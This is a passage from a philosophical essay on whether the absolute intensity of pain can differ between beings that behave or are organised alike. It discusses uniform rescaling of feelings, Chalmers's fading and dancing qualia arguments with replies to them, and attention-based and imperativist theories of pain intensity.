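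Attention is a harder case for premise 1. Severe pain influences choices, but it also stops people from reading, planning or following a conversation. A line of thought is not a pleasure or a pain, so scaling all feelings down equally might not weaken its hold on attention. If pain interrupts thought because of its absolute intensity, someone whose feelings were a hundredth as strong could read calmly through what would normally be agony, and the difference would show in their behaviour. A defender of premise 1 can reply that a book holds a reader's attention only as far as it feels interesting, and that this feeling would be weaker too. This reply is plausible for a novel, but less so for arithmetic done out of habit.

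An experiment could hardly settle this. Researchers can weaken a pain with a drug, but they have no way to weaken everything else a person feels in exactly the same proportion. Even if they did so by luck, their only evidence would be behaviour and reports, which on the relative view would not have changed.

### Whether the fit between feeling and effect fixes an amount

Some philosophers think that how pain feels explains its effects. If they are right, it may seem that a pain a hundredth as intense should have a hundredth of the effect.

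In *Painful Reasons*, O'Sullivan and Schroer (2012) give the example of someone stamping on your toe, after which you jump up and down, shout, and want the pain to stop. They argue that you want the pain to stop because it is unpleasant, not the other way round. They are arguing against functionalism, here the view that the unpleasantness of a pain consists in its typical causes and effects. On that view, they say, "pain makes people want it to stop" would be true by definition and explain nothing, whereas it seems to be a real explanation.

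They also argue that the hurt makes the response reasonable. Just as seeing a beer on the table gives a person a reason to believe that a beer is there, the awful feeling in the toe gives them a reason to want it to stop. If someone otherwise like us felt exactly that pain, we could not make sense of their not wanting it to end.

None of this conflicts with the relative view of motivation. A dog with faint feelings also leaves its food because its leg hurts, and its leg hurts more than the food pleases it. The same is true of reasons. A twinge is a poor reason for a person to abandon a good meal, but it may be reason enough for this dog, whose meal is only faintly good. O'Sullivan and Schroer show at most that the feeling comes before the effect in the order of explanation, which could be true of a feeling of any strength.

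In *Closing (or at Least Narrowing) the Explanatory Gap*, Farkas defines phenomenal functionalism as the view that at least part of what an experience does is grounded in how it feels. Farkas uses this view to answer Levine's question of why the firing of C-fibres goes with pain rather than another feeling, such as the smell of petrol. Levine looked for something in the firing itself that would suit it to pain. Farkas suggests looking at the job the firing does, which is to respond to damage and make the creature avoid it. Other mechanisms could have done this job, but in humans C-fibres happen to do it. The feeling of pain suits the job well because its unpleasantness makes a creature try to end it and its location in the body directs the creature to the injured part.

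The smell of petrol would be a poor substitute for pain. It has no felt location, so a creature would need a different smell for every part of the body. If the smell of onion signalled a hurt knee and the smell of burnt toast signalled a hurt hand, someone who hurt both at once might be unable to tell the smells apart. Pleasure would be a poor substitute too, because it is hard to imagine a pleasant feeling that by itself made creatures recoil.

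This is a good answer to the question of why damage produces pain and not something else. Farkas distinguishes that question from why a process produces exactly this feeling and not a slightly different one, and is unsure about the ​second. On a common-sense description of pain's job, a slightly stronger or weaker pain would seem to do it equally well. Likewise, if every shade of red looked slightly darker, the experiences would seem to match their causes as well as before. Farkas hesitates because science might find differences that common sense misses. Some philosophers now argue, for instance, that the detailed structure of colour experience rules out an unnoticed swap of red and green.

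The colour case is not much of a precedent for intensity. If swapping reds and greens fails, it fails because reds are related to the other colours differently from greens, so the swap would change the pattern. Uniformly rescaling intensity changes no proportions, so studying the proportions more closely would reveal no difference. A landmark at a fixed absolute intensity might rule out such a rescaling, for example a level of pain above which no creature of any kind can think, but Farkas's argument gives no reason to expect one.

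In *Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch proposes the closest tie between feeling and effect, arguing that pain, because it feels bad, necessarily makes whoever has it try to avoid it. Mørch adds that we can't conceive of pain having a different effect of its own, so anyone who knows how pain feels could predict its effects without having observed them. If Mørch is right, a creature whose pains and pleasures had swapped roles is impossible.

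The claim that pain repels by its nature doesn't exclude a creature whose pains and pleasures are all weaker, because its pain still feels bad and it still tries to avoid it. To exclude this creature, a defender of the view would have to add that a certain degree of badness makes a creature try with a certain degree of force, whatever else it is feeling. This is the absolute view of motivation again, and it doesn't follow from the original claim. The force would also have to be physical, such as how hard the muscles pull, because how strenuous the effort feels would shrink along with the creature's other feelings.

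### What else has to shrink

Premise 2 depends on the word "uniform". If pain alone became a hundredth as strong, the change would be easy to observe, because the animal in the earlier example would accept the food that came with a burn and keep eating while it was being burned.

The argument is about cases in which every feeling changes in intensity by the same proportion. In almost all ordinary experience of weaker pain, the pain is weaker relative to other feelings. A painkiller dulls the ache in a dog's leg without equally dulling its hunger, so the dog gets up and eats. A person compares a pinprick with a burn while their other feelings stay at their usual strength. Because we know weaker pain mostly from cases like these, it seems obvious that weak pain produces weak reactions.

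The rescaling also has to last a lifetime. If all of someone's feelings weakened overnight, the person might compare today's burn with the memory of last week's and say that everything felt less intense.

A less obvious problem is that Premise 2 says only that all the feelings keep their relative strengths, and feelings may not be the only things that move an animal. Suppose a rat has an unfelt habit of turning left, which moves it with a strength of 2. A shock on the left that deters it with a strength of 10 easily overcomes the habit. If every feeling the rat has becomes a hundredth as strong, the shock deters it with a strength of only 0.1, and the rat keeps turning left into the shock. Rescaling all its feelings uniformly has therefore changed its behaviour.

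People have motives of this sort too. A pianist with a cramp may want to finish a concert for the sake of the audience, not because of how finishing would feel. If the cramp gives a motive to stop of strength 8 and the commitment gives a motive to continue of strength 5, the pianist stops. If all feelings were a hundredth as intense, the motive to stop would fall to 0.08, the commitment would stay at 5, and the pianist would play on. Jevons could ignore such cases because he followed Bentham in holding that pleasure and pain motivate all action, but anyone who thinks that people care about things other than their own feelings can't ignore them.

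A defender of the argument could reply that the habit and the commitment might be weaker as well, or that something between feeling and action might amplify the feeling a hundredfold, so that the faint cramp again pulls with a strength of 8. Either change would keep the behaviour the same, but the rescaled pianist would then differ in some respect besides having fainter feelings.

### What happens as *k* approaches zero

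The algebra predicts the same behaviour for every positive *k*, however small. When *k* is exactly zero, every action is worth nothing, so an animal that acts only on its feelings has no reason to choose one action over another. Its behaviour therefore breaks down abruptly at zero, even though the change from a billionth of a feeling to no feeling is tiny.

An ideal balance shows the same suspicious-looking jump. It tips the same way however many times someone halves the weights in both pans, and stops only when the pans are empty. A real balance stops responding well before that because of friction.

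In the discussion of Schukraft's summary, Michael St Jules suggested that firing rates could represent degrees of good and bad feeling almost continuously, and Gavin Taylor replied that noise limits how finely neurons can do this. If felt intensity depends on the size of a nerve signal, a signal a billionth as large would be lost in the noise, unless the noise shrank too. Amplifying the signal to compensate would also amplify any noise already in it.

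The phrase "as close to zero as one likes" is therefore too strong if intensity depends on signal size. If it doesn't, noise sets no lower limit, because the signals could stay at full strength while the feelings faded. But this is a much bolder assumption, because it involves two nervous systems that do exactly the same things and differ only in what they feel like. It resembles the "fading qualia" cases that philosophers use to test whether such a difference makes sense.

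Conclusion 4 does not depend on extreme values of *k*. If two dogs behave the same way but one suffers ten times as much as the other, then behaviour does not fix how much they suffer. Extreme values matter for the claim that an animal's pain might be negligible however desperately it struggles.

### From behaviour to all the physical facts

According to Premise 3, a being with rescaled feelings is possible. The support for this claim depends on what else the being must share with the original.

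If the copy need only behave like the original, the premise doesn't have to rest on imagination. Suppose one animal's nervous system sends a strong signal from a wound to the brain areas that choose an action, while another's sends a signal a hundredth as strong and amplifies it a hundredfold just before the choice. Engineers build circuits of both kinds, and with low enough noise the two animals would behave alike. If felt intensity depends on the signal before amplification, and the same holds for the animals' other feelings, then the second animal feels a hundredth of what the first feels. Nobody knows whether intensity depends on that signal, but some case of this sort should be possible on any theory that makes intensity depend on inner workings that behaviour leaves open. On such a theory, all three claims about absolute intensity hold with respect to behaviour: intensity really varies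 between beings that behave alike, nobody can know it from behaviour alone, and behaviour alone can't explain it.

If the argument is about functional organisation instead of behaviour, the amplifier doesn't support it, because an amplifier is itself a difference in functional organisation. Premise 3 now requires a functional duplicate whose feelings are all fainter, and the main support for it is that people can apparently conceive of one. This is good evidence that a functional description doesn't explain intensity, since someone could follow a complete description of what every part of a nervous system does and still reasonably wonder how strong its pains are. The description also leaves us ignorant of their strength, unless we have some independent way of finding it out. But conceivability is poor evidence that intensity really varies between functional duplicates. A person who knows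 no chemistry can apparently conceive of water that isn't H₂O, even though there is no such thing.

A materialist who identifies pain with a process in living nerve tissue, rather than with the function that process performs, can still accept that a functional duplicate in silicon feels less pain, or none.

That way out is unavailable if the two dogs share all physical facts, not just their functional organisation. They are then identical atom for atom, but one feels a hundredth of what the other feels. If this is possible, materialism is false, because the physical facts do not determine how much a dog suffers. Levine's warning against Kripke also applies here. He repeats in *On Leaving Out What It's Like* that conceiving of such cases reveals a gap in explanation but does not refute materialism.

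Even a dualist, who thinks that experience is not physical, can deny that the two dogs could exist side by side. If the laws of nature link each brain state to one intensity of feeling, two physically identical dogs suffer equally in the actual world, and their suffering would differ only if the laws were different.

Polger and Sufka would reject even the claim about explanation, because they think a well-supported identity leaves nothing to explain. Nobody who accepts the atomic theory of the elements still wonders whether gold is the element with atomic number 79. Polger and Sufka regard intensity as a promising case for such an identity, because activity recorded from pain fibres parallels people's ratings of how much a stimulus hurts.

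Finding the right identity for absolute intensity would be harder than this suggests. Suppose that the relevant nerves fire at most 100 times a second in one dog and at most 50 times a second in another, and that an injury makes both fire at 50. If the intensity of pain is the firing rate, the two dogs are in equal pain. If it is the firing rate as a share of the dog's maximum, the second dog's pain is twice as strong. The two proposals agree on how pains within either dog compare, since doubling the rate also doubles the share, so ratings and recordings that compare pains in the same animal will fit both. A materialist could be certain that the physical facts settle whether the second dog suffers more, know all of those facts, and still not know whether it does.

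## Whether a functional duplicate could feel less

If one dog's nerves can fire twice as fast as another's, that difference in organisation might explain why one dog suffers more. A functional duplicate has the same organisation as the original, so no such difference could explain why it felt less. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that a duplicate would feel exactly what the original feels. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience.) If he is right, a silicon duplicate of a dog in agony is also in agony, and a dog that feels only a twinge must be organised differently.

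### The principle of organisational invariance

According to Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance, any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has qualitatively identical experiences. A description of a functional organisation lists the system's components, their possible states, and the rules by which each component's next state and the system's outputs depend on earlier states and inputs. It omits what the components are made of. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine what the system would do in any situation, and Chalmers thinks the level of single neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain. The two systems must also be in matching states, because systems with the same organisation can have different experiences if one is asleep and the other awake.

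Suppose engineers copy a brain in silicon, making every signal a hundredth as large and every component a hundred times as sensitive. If we ignore noise, each part of the copy changes state exactly when its counterpart does, so the copy has the same organisation as the brain. Chalmers's principle then implies that a headache in the copy hurts just as much. But if the strength of a feeling is proportional to the physical size of the signals, everything the copy feels is a hundredth as strong, even though the organisation is the same.

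Chalmers intends the principle as a law of nature, not a truth of logic. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and naturally possible if it could happen under the actual laws of nature. A spaceship that travels faster than light is logically possible but not naturally possible. Chalmers grants that people can conceive of a duplicate with different feelings or none, but this does not refute the principle, just as conceiving of a world without relativity does not refute Einstein's theory. The principle would not close the explanatory gap, since the law might be a brute fact. Chalmers notes that his view is compatible with some forms of dualism.

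### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Chalmers argues for the principle by assuming that it is false and drawing out a consequence that is hard to believe. Suppose a silicon duplicate of his brain, which he calls Robot, would feel nothing. Surgeons could then turn Chalmers into a copy of Robot in small steps:

1. They replace one neuron with a chip. Tiny converters translate the electrical and chemical signals that reach it into digital ones, and translate its output back. The chip responds just as the neuron did, so the rest of the brain carries on as before.
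2. They replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so the surgeons remove the converters between them.
3. They work outwards from there, and keep converters only at the edge of the growing patch of silicon.
4. They replace the last neuron. The brain is now all silicon, but its organisation is the same as at the start.

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, with bright red and yellow uniforms, a shouting crowd and a throbbing headache. In his thought experiment, chips replace his neurons one by one and he has no experience by the end, so it must either vanish at a single step or fade. He finds a sudden disappearance bizarre because surgeons could then turn a whole field of experience on and off by swapping one neuron for a chip and back, and because no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump.

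The remaining possibility is that experience fades along the series. Chalmers calls the man halfway along it Joe. Joe sees a tepid pink where Chalmers sees bright red, and many shades that look different to Chalmers look alike to Joe. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble, and instead of a throbbing headache he has "only the mildest twinge". But Joe's brain has the same organisation as Chalmers's, so he behaves the same way. He admires the vivid uniforms, complains about the noise and says that his head is throbbing.

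Joe is wrong about everything he is experiencing, though he is rational, attentive and free of any malfunction. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their functioning changes with it, and they don't keep believing that they are wide awake. Some blind people with brain damage insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their ability to form beliefs is impaired, while Joe's is intact.

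John Searle suggested that the patient might know what was happening. He would want to cry out that he was going blind, but would hear his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that the brain has no place for this new belief, because the remaining neurons do just what they did before. It would be odd if the silicon had added a horror that the patient could not express. He concludes that the feelings probably don't fade, and that Robot feels as much as he does.

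Chalmers offers this as an argument about plausibility, not a proof, and some theorists accept that consciousness would fade. In integrated information theory, a quantity called Φ measures how conscious a system is. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that on Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch's version of the theory, Φ would gradually fall as digital simulations replaced neurons, and would be negligible by the end. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), Chalmers still holds that silicon is as good a basis for consciousness as carbon, and that what matters is how the parts connect.

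### A duplicate that keeps every distinction

Joe's feelings are weaker than Chalmers's, and he has also lost distinctions between them. A uniform rescaling weakens feelings without removing any distinctions. Suppose Sam is a silicon duplicate of a man at the game, and everything Sam feels or has ever felt is a hundredth as strong as it is for the man. The table compares Sam with the man and with a patient in whom only the pain circuits are silicon, assuming that silicon produces feelings a hundredth as strong.

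| | Original | Sam | Only the pain circuits in silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unpleasantness of the noise | 20 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Enjoyment of the game | 40 | 0.4 | 40 |
| "The headache is worse than the noise" | True | True | False |
| "The headache outweighs my enjoyment" | True | True | False |

Sam is right whenever he compares his own feelings with each other. He can truly say that the headache is three times as bad as the noise. If the original man can truly say that he hasn't had a worse headache all year, so can Sam, because Sam's earlier headaches were also a hundredth as strong as the original man's.

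Chalmers makes a similar point about colour. He says the fading argument can't rule out a duplicate who sees blue where he sees red, because the duplicate's experience has the same structure as his own. He adds that when people partway towards such an inversion claim to have intense experiences, they "may still be having intense experiences". Whether the same is true of Sam depends on what he means by "intense".

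Suppose Sam says that his headache is excruciating. He may well be right if the word means "near the top of my own range", but he is wrong if it means a fixed strength, say anything above 50. Children seem to learn the word in a way that suits the first meaning. When a child breaks an arm and screams, an adult calls the pain excruciating, and the child attaches the word to whatever it is feeling, without anyone checking that feeling against a fixed standard.

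But people also use "excruciating" as if it meant the same for everyone. A doctor who hears it from two patients assumes that they are suffering about equally. If the doctor found out that Sam's worst pain felt the way a hangnail feels to other people, the doctor might well say that Sam had no idea what excruciating pain was. Ordinary usage therefore doesn't settle whether Sam is mistaken in calling the pain excruciating.

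Sam can also avoid the word and think that his head hurts *this* much. Hawthorne's *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* examines a theory of such concepts, which a person forms by attending to a present feeling. On this theory, the concept's meaning is the kind of feeling itself. If that is right, Sam can't be wrong that his headache is this strong. He can still be wrong that it is as bad as someone else's, but nobody can make that comparison just by attending to their own headache.

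Chalmers's objection to Joe depends on the observation that rational people who pay attention generally judge their own experiences correctly. The evidence for this comes from judgements that others can test to some extent. For example, a patient who says that the pain is worse than yesterday's might also take more painkillers and sleep less. But nobody has tested whether people are right about the absolute strength of their pain, so the observation gives little reason to think that Sam is impossible.

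If "excruciating" does mean a fixed strength, Sam is wrong about something important, because he sincerely believes he is suffering terribly when he is not. But he makes only one mistake, while Joe makes hundreds. Sam is like a bathroom scale that is labelled in kilograms but reads in pounds, which gets every proportion right and only the unit wrong.

The patient in the last column of the table is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks silicon weakens feeling. If surgeons replace his pain circuits first, his headache falls to 0.6 while the noise stays at 20. He still says the headache is worse, because his organisation hasn't changed. He is wrong about how his feelings compare, which is the kind of mistake Chalmers finds incredible in Joe. Feelings may weaken unequally during the operation even if they have all weakened equally by the end.

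To avoid this, someone who believes in Sam could suppose that a brain's material affects all its feelings together. The strength of every feeling might depend, for instance, on the proportion of neurons left in the whole brain. The patient's headache, the noise and his enjoyment would then weaken together, whichever circuits the surgeons replaced first. But this is a specific hypothesis about how brains produce feeling, and it needs its own evidence.

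### Switching between a strong and a weak circuit

Chalmers has a second argument, aimed at duplicates that are conscious but feel something different. In Sam's case, the original brain is replaced in ten equal stages, over which the feelings fall to a hundredth of their original strength. If each stage weakened them by the same proportion, that proportion would be about 37 per cent, since 0.63 to the tenth power is about 0.01. If some stages weaken them less, others must weaken them more. So at some stage, two brains differ in only a tenth of their parts, but one has a headache at least about 37 per cent weaker than the other's.

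Suppose the first stage makes this difference. Surgeons build the silicon version of that tenth of the brain, place it in the man's head as a backup and add a switch that gives either the neurons or the silicon control of the rest of the brain. When the surgeons switch to the silicon, the headache should drop from 60 to 38, and when they switch back, it should return to 60.

The man notices nothing and shows no surprise, because his brain goes through the same pattern of states as it would have if nobody had touched the switch. In Chalmers's main version, an apple looks red, then blue, then red again, and the subject never realises it. Chalmers also considers silicon that produces no experience, in which case the switch makes feelings go "from vivid to tepid and back". He finds it extremely implausible that anyone could miss such changes while paying full attention.

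The switching argument is a stronger objection to uniform rescaling than the fading argument is. Sam's comparisons among his own feelings are all true, whereas the man with the switch falsely judges that his headache is as bad as it was a second ago. Chalmers originally considered the switching argument the stronger of his two, but he now prefers the fading argument, according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025). His original ranking seems right against someone who believes only in uniform differences of intensity.

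The man's mistake depends on memory, because he can only compare his present pain with one he remembers. His memory has the same functional organisation after the flip, so it still represents the earlier headache as equal to the present one. If remembering a pain involves feeling a faint echo of it, the echo may have weakened by the same 37 per cent. He could then be right about everything he feels at each moment, and wrong only about how his feelings have changed.

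This mistake is milder than the one in an example of Hawthorne's. Fred sees an unbroken expanse of red. In his physical duplicate, Twin Fred, the right half of the scene switches between red and blue several times in five minutes, and he can't tell when. Both men repeatedly judge that the left and right halves look the same. Both are right at three minutes, but at four minutes Twin Fred's right half is blue, so he is wrong about two colours he is experiencing at the same time. The equivalent for pain would be a man whose hands hurt equally until the pain in one faded, and who still thought they hurt equally. Nobody makes this kind of mistake when all feelings weaken together.

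People misremember old pains, such as last year's toothache, which makes the case less strange. It's still hard to accept, because here the gap is a second and the man is attending to his head the whole time. If a headache can lose over a third of its strength without seeming to ease, the impression that a pain is steady is little evidence that it is. Chalmers adds that such changes might be happening to everyone. The molecules in brain cells change constantly while the cells go on doing the same job, so if feelings depended on these details, a headache might grow and shrink all day without anyone noticing.

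The argument allows some differences. Suppose people can't notice a pain weakening by 5 per cent. If each of the ten stages weakened all feelings by 5 per cent, no flip of the switch would produce a noticeable change, but the finished duplicate's feelings would be 40 per cent weaker than the original's. Chalmers allows for small unnoticed differences in colour and considers them uninteresting, but 40 per cent less suffering is not trivial.

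Chalmers also suggests an experience probably depends mostly on a small area of the brain. If so, surgeons could swap the whole area at once, and an unnoticed difference could not exceed 5 per cent. Someone who thinks the strength of feeling depends on the whole brain will not accept this. The switching argument also can't test whether feelings depend on a being's past, because a switch can't change it. Chalmers thinks it implausible that distant history affects present feelings except through the physical structure it leaves behind.

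### Mogensen's reply from vagueness

Mogensen defends the possibility that silicon duplicates lack consciousness, without supposing that anyone in the series of gradual replacements has faded experiences. An experience might be a certain pattern of activity that has to occur in a brain. As surgeons replaced the neurons with silicon, the pattern would stay the same, but it would gradually become unclear whether the thing in the skull was still a brain. Mogensen compares this to replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle bit by bit with gold. At some point there is no fact of the matter about whether it is a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else.

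In the same way, there may be no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely doesn't have a different, fainter one, so his headache never becomes a twinge. Chalmers objected that a conscious being would be badly wrong about its experience, but on this account nobody in the series is definitely both conscious and wrong.

The reply needs a further assumption, because surgeons could replace all the neurons for vision first. Joe might then hear and smell normally but see nothing, without being aware that he sees nothing. Mogensen avoids this result by assuming neural holism, the view that activity in one part of the brain is conscious only as part of a pattern that binds many parts together. On this view, Joe has either the whole original experience or none of it, or there is no fact about which.

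Holism is controversial, though Chalmers accepts a closely related view. One reason for doubting it is the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But on that theory, people could have experiences they cannot report, which would weaken Chalmers's assumption that people know what they experience.

Mogensen designed the part of the reply about vagueness so that no weaker experience ever occurs, which means it doesn't support the view that experiences differ in intensity. Someone who accepts it can still say that every headache in the series either throbs at full strength or doesn't exist. If this is right, showing that silicon can't feel wouldn't show that a half-silicon brain feels half as much.

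Holism is more useful because it makes it easier to see how a change of material could affect all of a being's feelings together. For example, one hypothesis is that the strength of those feelings depends on the proportion of neurons in the whole brain. But holism doesn't imply this hypothesis. Even if the headache exists because of the whole pattern, its strength might not depend on the proportion of neurons.

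Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, a single neuron makes the difference between a brain and something else, so the original experience disappears suddenly. Mogensen gives them an analogy. Someone writes that Teru is wearing bright yellow socks, then copies the sentence repeatedly, pressing the pencil more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but every legible copy describes equally bright socks. Likewise, whatever carries an experience could decay while the experience presents the world as vividly as ever, until nothing is left to carry it.

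If a man's foot seems to hurt as badly as before, it's hard to see why he would suffer less because whatever carries the pain has become fainter. The analogy might seem to show how he could miss such a change. If people learn about their experiences mainly through what those experiences present, he might be aware of severe damage in his foot without noticing that the experience itself was fainter.

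Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, suggests another kind of fading, in which the quantity of Joe's experience falls while its quality stays the same. Joe would then not be failing to notice a change in quality. But Bostrom warns that calling this quantity "intensity" could mislead, because an intense pain feels different from a mild one, while a smaller quantity of the same pain feels the same as a larger one. Sam's headache is supposed to be milder, so this kind of fading doesn't describe it.

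### Whether an altered brain can report its own feelings

In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel (2024) questions the assumption that Joe would know what he was feeling. He points out that Chalmers's argument is for people who have not yet decided whether Robot is conscious. Robot says that it has vivid experiences, but these people can't simply believe it, or they would need no argument. The series runs by tiny steps from Chalmers, whose reports they trust, to Robot, whose reports they don't. Joe is somewhere between the two, so it isn't clear whether they should trust his reports.

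Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe's mistake could arise, using a deliberately crude model. In this model, people know their experiences through an introspection module that gets information from other parts of the brain. Surgeons leave the module alone but replace the visual area with silicon that produces no experience of red. The silicon sends the module the same signal that the neurons would have sent, so the module still produces a report of red. Schwitzgebel compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns its red light green, where even someone with good eyesight would get the tree's color wrong.

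If the surgeons replaced the introspection module itself, the person might lack the concepts and memory needed to notice a change. Schwitzgebel thinks something similar happens to everyone on a small scale. A person sees one shade of maroon, blinks, sees a slightly different maroon and notices no difference. The philosopher Ned Block had already disputed Chalmers's claim that nothing is wrong with Joe, on the grounds that Joe's introspection is failing completely. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because his organisation is normal, but the dispute is about whether normal organisation is enough. Block does grant that no familiar case involves an error as large as Joe's.

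This reply does help someone who believes in differences of intensity. If a pain circuit sends the same signal whether the pain it produces is strong or weak, the person will report a strong pain either way. We would then expect Sam to believe he is in agony, and the other man not to notice that his headache has weakened. Sam's case also doesn't require the massive error for which Block finds no precedent, because Sam makes at most one mistake, about a quantity that no ordinary person has been able to check.

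But the reply also makes ordinary reports less informative. Schwitzgebel can start from people whose reports of being conscious are trustworthy and ask how far to extend that trust. There is no comparable group whose reports of absolute intensity can be trusted from the start. If Sam's cry of agony doesn't show how strong his pain is, the same cry from a person with an unaltered brain doesn't show it either, unless there is some independent reason to think the two brains produce feelings of different strengths.

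Schwitzgebel's objection doesn't provide such a reason, and he reaches a conclusion similar to Chalmers's on other grounds. He argues that the universe probably contains many species with complex behaviour and very different internal structures, and that it would be remarkable luck if humans were among the few with the right material for consciousness. But this argument tells us little about intensity, because species could differ in how strongly they feel pain without any such coincidence.

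## Theories that define intensity by what it does

The arguments about silicon brains concern whether a pain's strength could change while its effects stayed the same, so they treat the two as separate. Some philosophers think a pain's strength is part of what the pain does. It might be the amount of attention the pain takes up, or the range of other goals it overrides. On a theory like this, a functional duplicate's pains are just as strong as the original's because they take up as much attention and override the same goals. Chalmers's thought experiment about surgeons is then not needed to reach that conclusion.

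### Pain as a gauge of damage

A simpler theory, representationalism, says that an experience feels the way it does because of what it represents. A pain represents a disturbance in some part of the body, and on the simplest version a more intense pain represents a larger disturbance. Klein and Martínez, in *Imperativism and Pain Intensity*, reject this view but see its appeal as an explanation of intensity, since many things in the world vary in size and a pain that represents one of them could easily vary too.

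The difficulty is that pain can change while the injury stays the same. Klein and Martínez point out that the pain of a single injury can ebb and return over a day, with rest, with painkillers or for no apparent reason, and that people conclude the pain has changed, not the injury. A representationalist can answer that the pain is sometimes inaccurate, like a faulty gauge. But someone who takes ibuprofen for a sprained ankle doesn't seem to be under the illusion that the ankle has partly healed.

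Brian Cutter and Michael Tye defend a more careful version, which Kauppinen (2020) describes as the standard one in *Relational Imperativism About Affective Valence*. They hold that a pain also represents the bodily disturbance as bad to some degree, and that one pain feels worse than another because it represents its disturbance as worse. The ibuprofen then changes how bad the sprain seems, not how big it seems. They suggest that a pain represents badness by tracking it, meaning that it reliably varies with what is actually bad for the creature.

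If tracking determines how a pain feels, the two dogs' pains feel the same, because both reliably go with the same kinds of injury and so represent the same thing. Since this theory measures pain by something outside the animal's mind, it might provide a scale for all animals, but it is hard to know how to apply that scale to bodies of different sizes. A cut two centimetres deep is minor for a horse but would kill a mouse. The idea that pain represents a disturbance doesn't settle whether to measure the wound by its depth or by its danger to the animal.

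### Pain as a demand on attention

Soland (2026), in *Pain Intensities*, raises another problem for the gauge view. An object at 41°C feels only slightly hotter than one at 40°C. If the strength of the sensation represented temperature, an object at 42°C would feel only slightly hotter again. But heat begins to hurt at about 42°C, and the sensation becomes sharply stronger as it turns into pain. This is less clearly a problem for the idea that pain represents damage, because the danger to the skin might also rise steeply around that temperature.

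Soland proposes that a pain's sensory intensity, meaning how strong the sensation is rather than how unpleasant it is, reflects how much of its limited attention the brain gives to its representation of the harmful stimulus. When a hand touches a hot pan, the more attention the representation of the heat takes up, the stronger the pain feels. The jump at 42°C would then occur because harmful heat draws attention in a way that pleasant warmth does not.

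Pain seems to compete for attention with whatever else a person is doing. Soland cites Eccleston (1995), who found that people with significant chronic pain did much worse on demanding mental tasks. Soland also cites Buhle and Wager (2010), who bring together many studies in which a demanding task made people's pain less intense. Legrain, Perchet and García-Larrea (2009) found similar competition in the brain between pain processing and unrelated activity.

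Brain imaging gives the theory some further support. Researchers used to treat joint activity across a widespread set of brain regions, the "pain matrix", as the signature of pain. Iannetti and Mouraux (2010) and Legrain and colleagues (2011) showed that harmless stimuli activate the same regions, and proposed that the network responds to whatever stands out. The network's activity still rises with the strength of a painful stimulus. Soland attributes this to contrast, since a stronger stimulus stands out more and so attracts more attention. Soland gives a similar account of hearing in *Does Loudness Represent Sound Intensity?* (2021). A tone can lose up to half its loudness when it follows a more intense tone of the same pitch, perhaps because it no longer stands out.

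These findings show that pain takes up attention and that drawing attention away weakens pain, but not that intensity and attention are the same quantity. Aspirin also weakens pain, and that does not mean the intensity of a headache is a lack of aspirin. The better argument for Soland's theory is that a single quantity would explain why strong pains are hard to ignore, why distraction helps and why the sensation jumps at the threshold.

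People can also direct their attention deliberately. A patient waiting for test results may study a faint ache for an hour, and the ache may stay faint. In the paper on loudness, Soland counts deliberate attention, and accepts that the voice a listener picks out at a party is in one sense louder than the others, though the speaker doesn't seem to have raised it. In *Pains You Can’t Ignore*, Burgess (2026) defines the intensity of a pain as the degree to which it demands involuntary attention. On this definition the ache is mild however closely the patient studies it, because the patient could turn to a crossword and forget it.

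Burgess explains the demand for attention with global workspace theory. On this theory, many unconscious processes run in the brain at once and compete to enter a workspace with limited capacity. Whatever enters becomes conscious because the workspace makes it available to the systems for memory, planning and speech. An intense pain, on this account, forces its way in even when the person is trying to think about something else. Burgess locates intensity in how a pain represents something rather than in what it represents, so two pains could represent the same sprain as equally serious but differ in how strongly they demand attention.

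Something can demand attention without causing suffering. In one of Soland's examples, people can't help noticing their own name across a crowded room, which need not be unpleasant. Burgess therefore combines the account of intensity with the main existing theories of what makes pain bad. Soland thinks that affective intensity, or how unpleasant a pain is, needs a separate account. So even if Soland is right about sensory intensity, we would still not know from that which of the two dogs suffers more.

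Cochrane, in *Consciousness, attention, and the motivation-affect system*, connects unpleasantness with attention more closely. An animal's motives compete to control its behavior, and Cochrane thinks the pleasantness or unpleasantness of experience largely settles the competition, by steering a kind of attention that brings goals and stimuli into consciousness. But if unpleasantness steers attention, the two are distinct, and a faint unpleasantness might steer attention as well as an intense one if its competitors were equally faint.

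Suppose, though, that intensity is a share of attention. A toothache takes up 60 per cent of a woman's attention, and a conversation gets the other 40. If the toothache became a hundredth as strong, it would take up 0.6 per cent, leaving 99.4 per cent for other things. She would probably follow the conversation much better, and her friends might notice. The shares can't all shrink because they must add up to 100 per cent, so a uniform rescaling is impossible if every feeling has a share and nothing other than feelings takes up the freed attention.

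Burgess's definition has a similar result. If the pull of a pain and a person's power to resist it both fell to a hundredth of what they were, the pain would be exactly as hard to ignore as before and so, by this definition, just as intense.

### Pain as a command with a priority

Klein and Martínez hold that a pain is a command, such as "Protect this body part!", a view called imperativism. A command can be obeyed or disobeyed but isn't true or false. Cutter and Tye objected that, on this view, a mild pain would differ in intensity from a severe one only as a polite request differs from the same request shouted. The two requests differ in tone but require the same thing. Klein and Martínez agree that politeness doesn't change a command's content, so they look for a difference in the command itself.

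Klein and Martínez's model is Autovon, a Cold War telephone network meant to work during a nuclear attack. Its keypads had four extra keys that callers used to set a call's priority. If necessary, a higher-priority call cut off a lower-priority one, and only the White House could use the highest level. The priority applied to the call, not to the subject of the conversation. Klein and Martínez note that if the White House had used the highest level to order a pizza, the call would have gone through ahead of all others, but the pizza would not have been delivered any faster.

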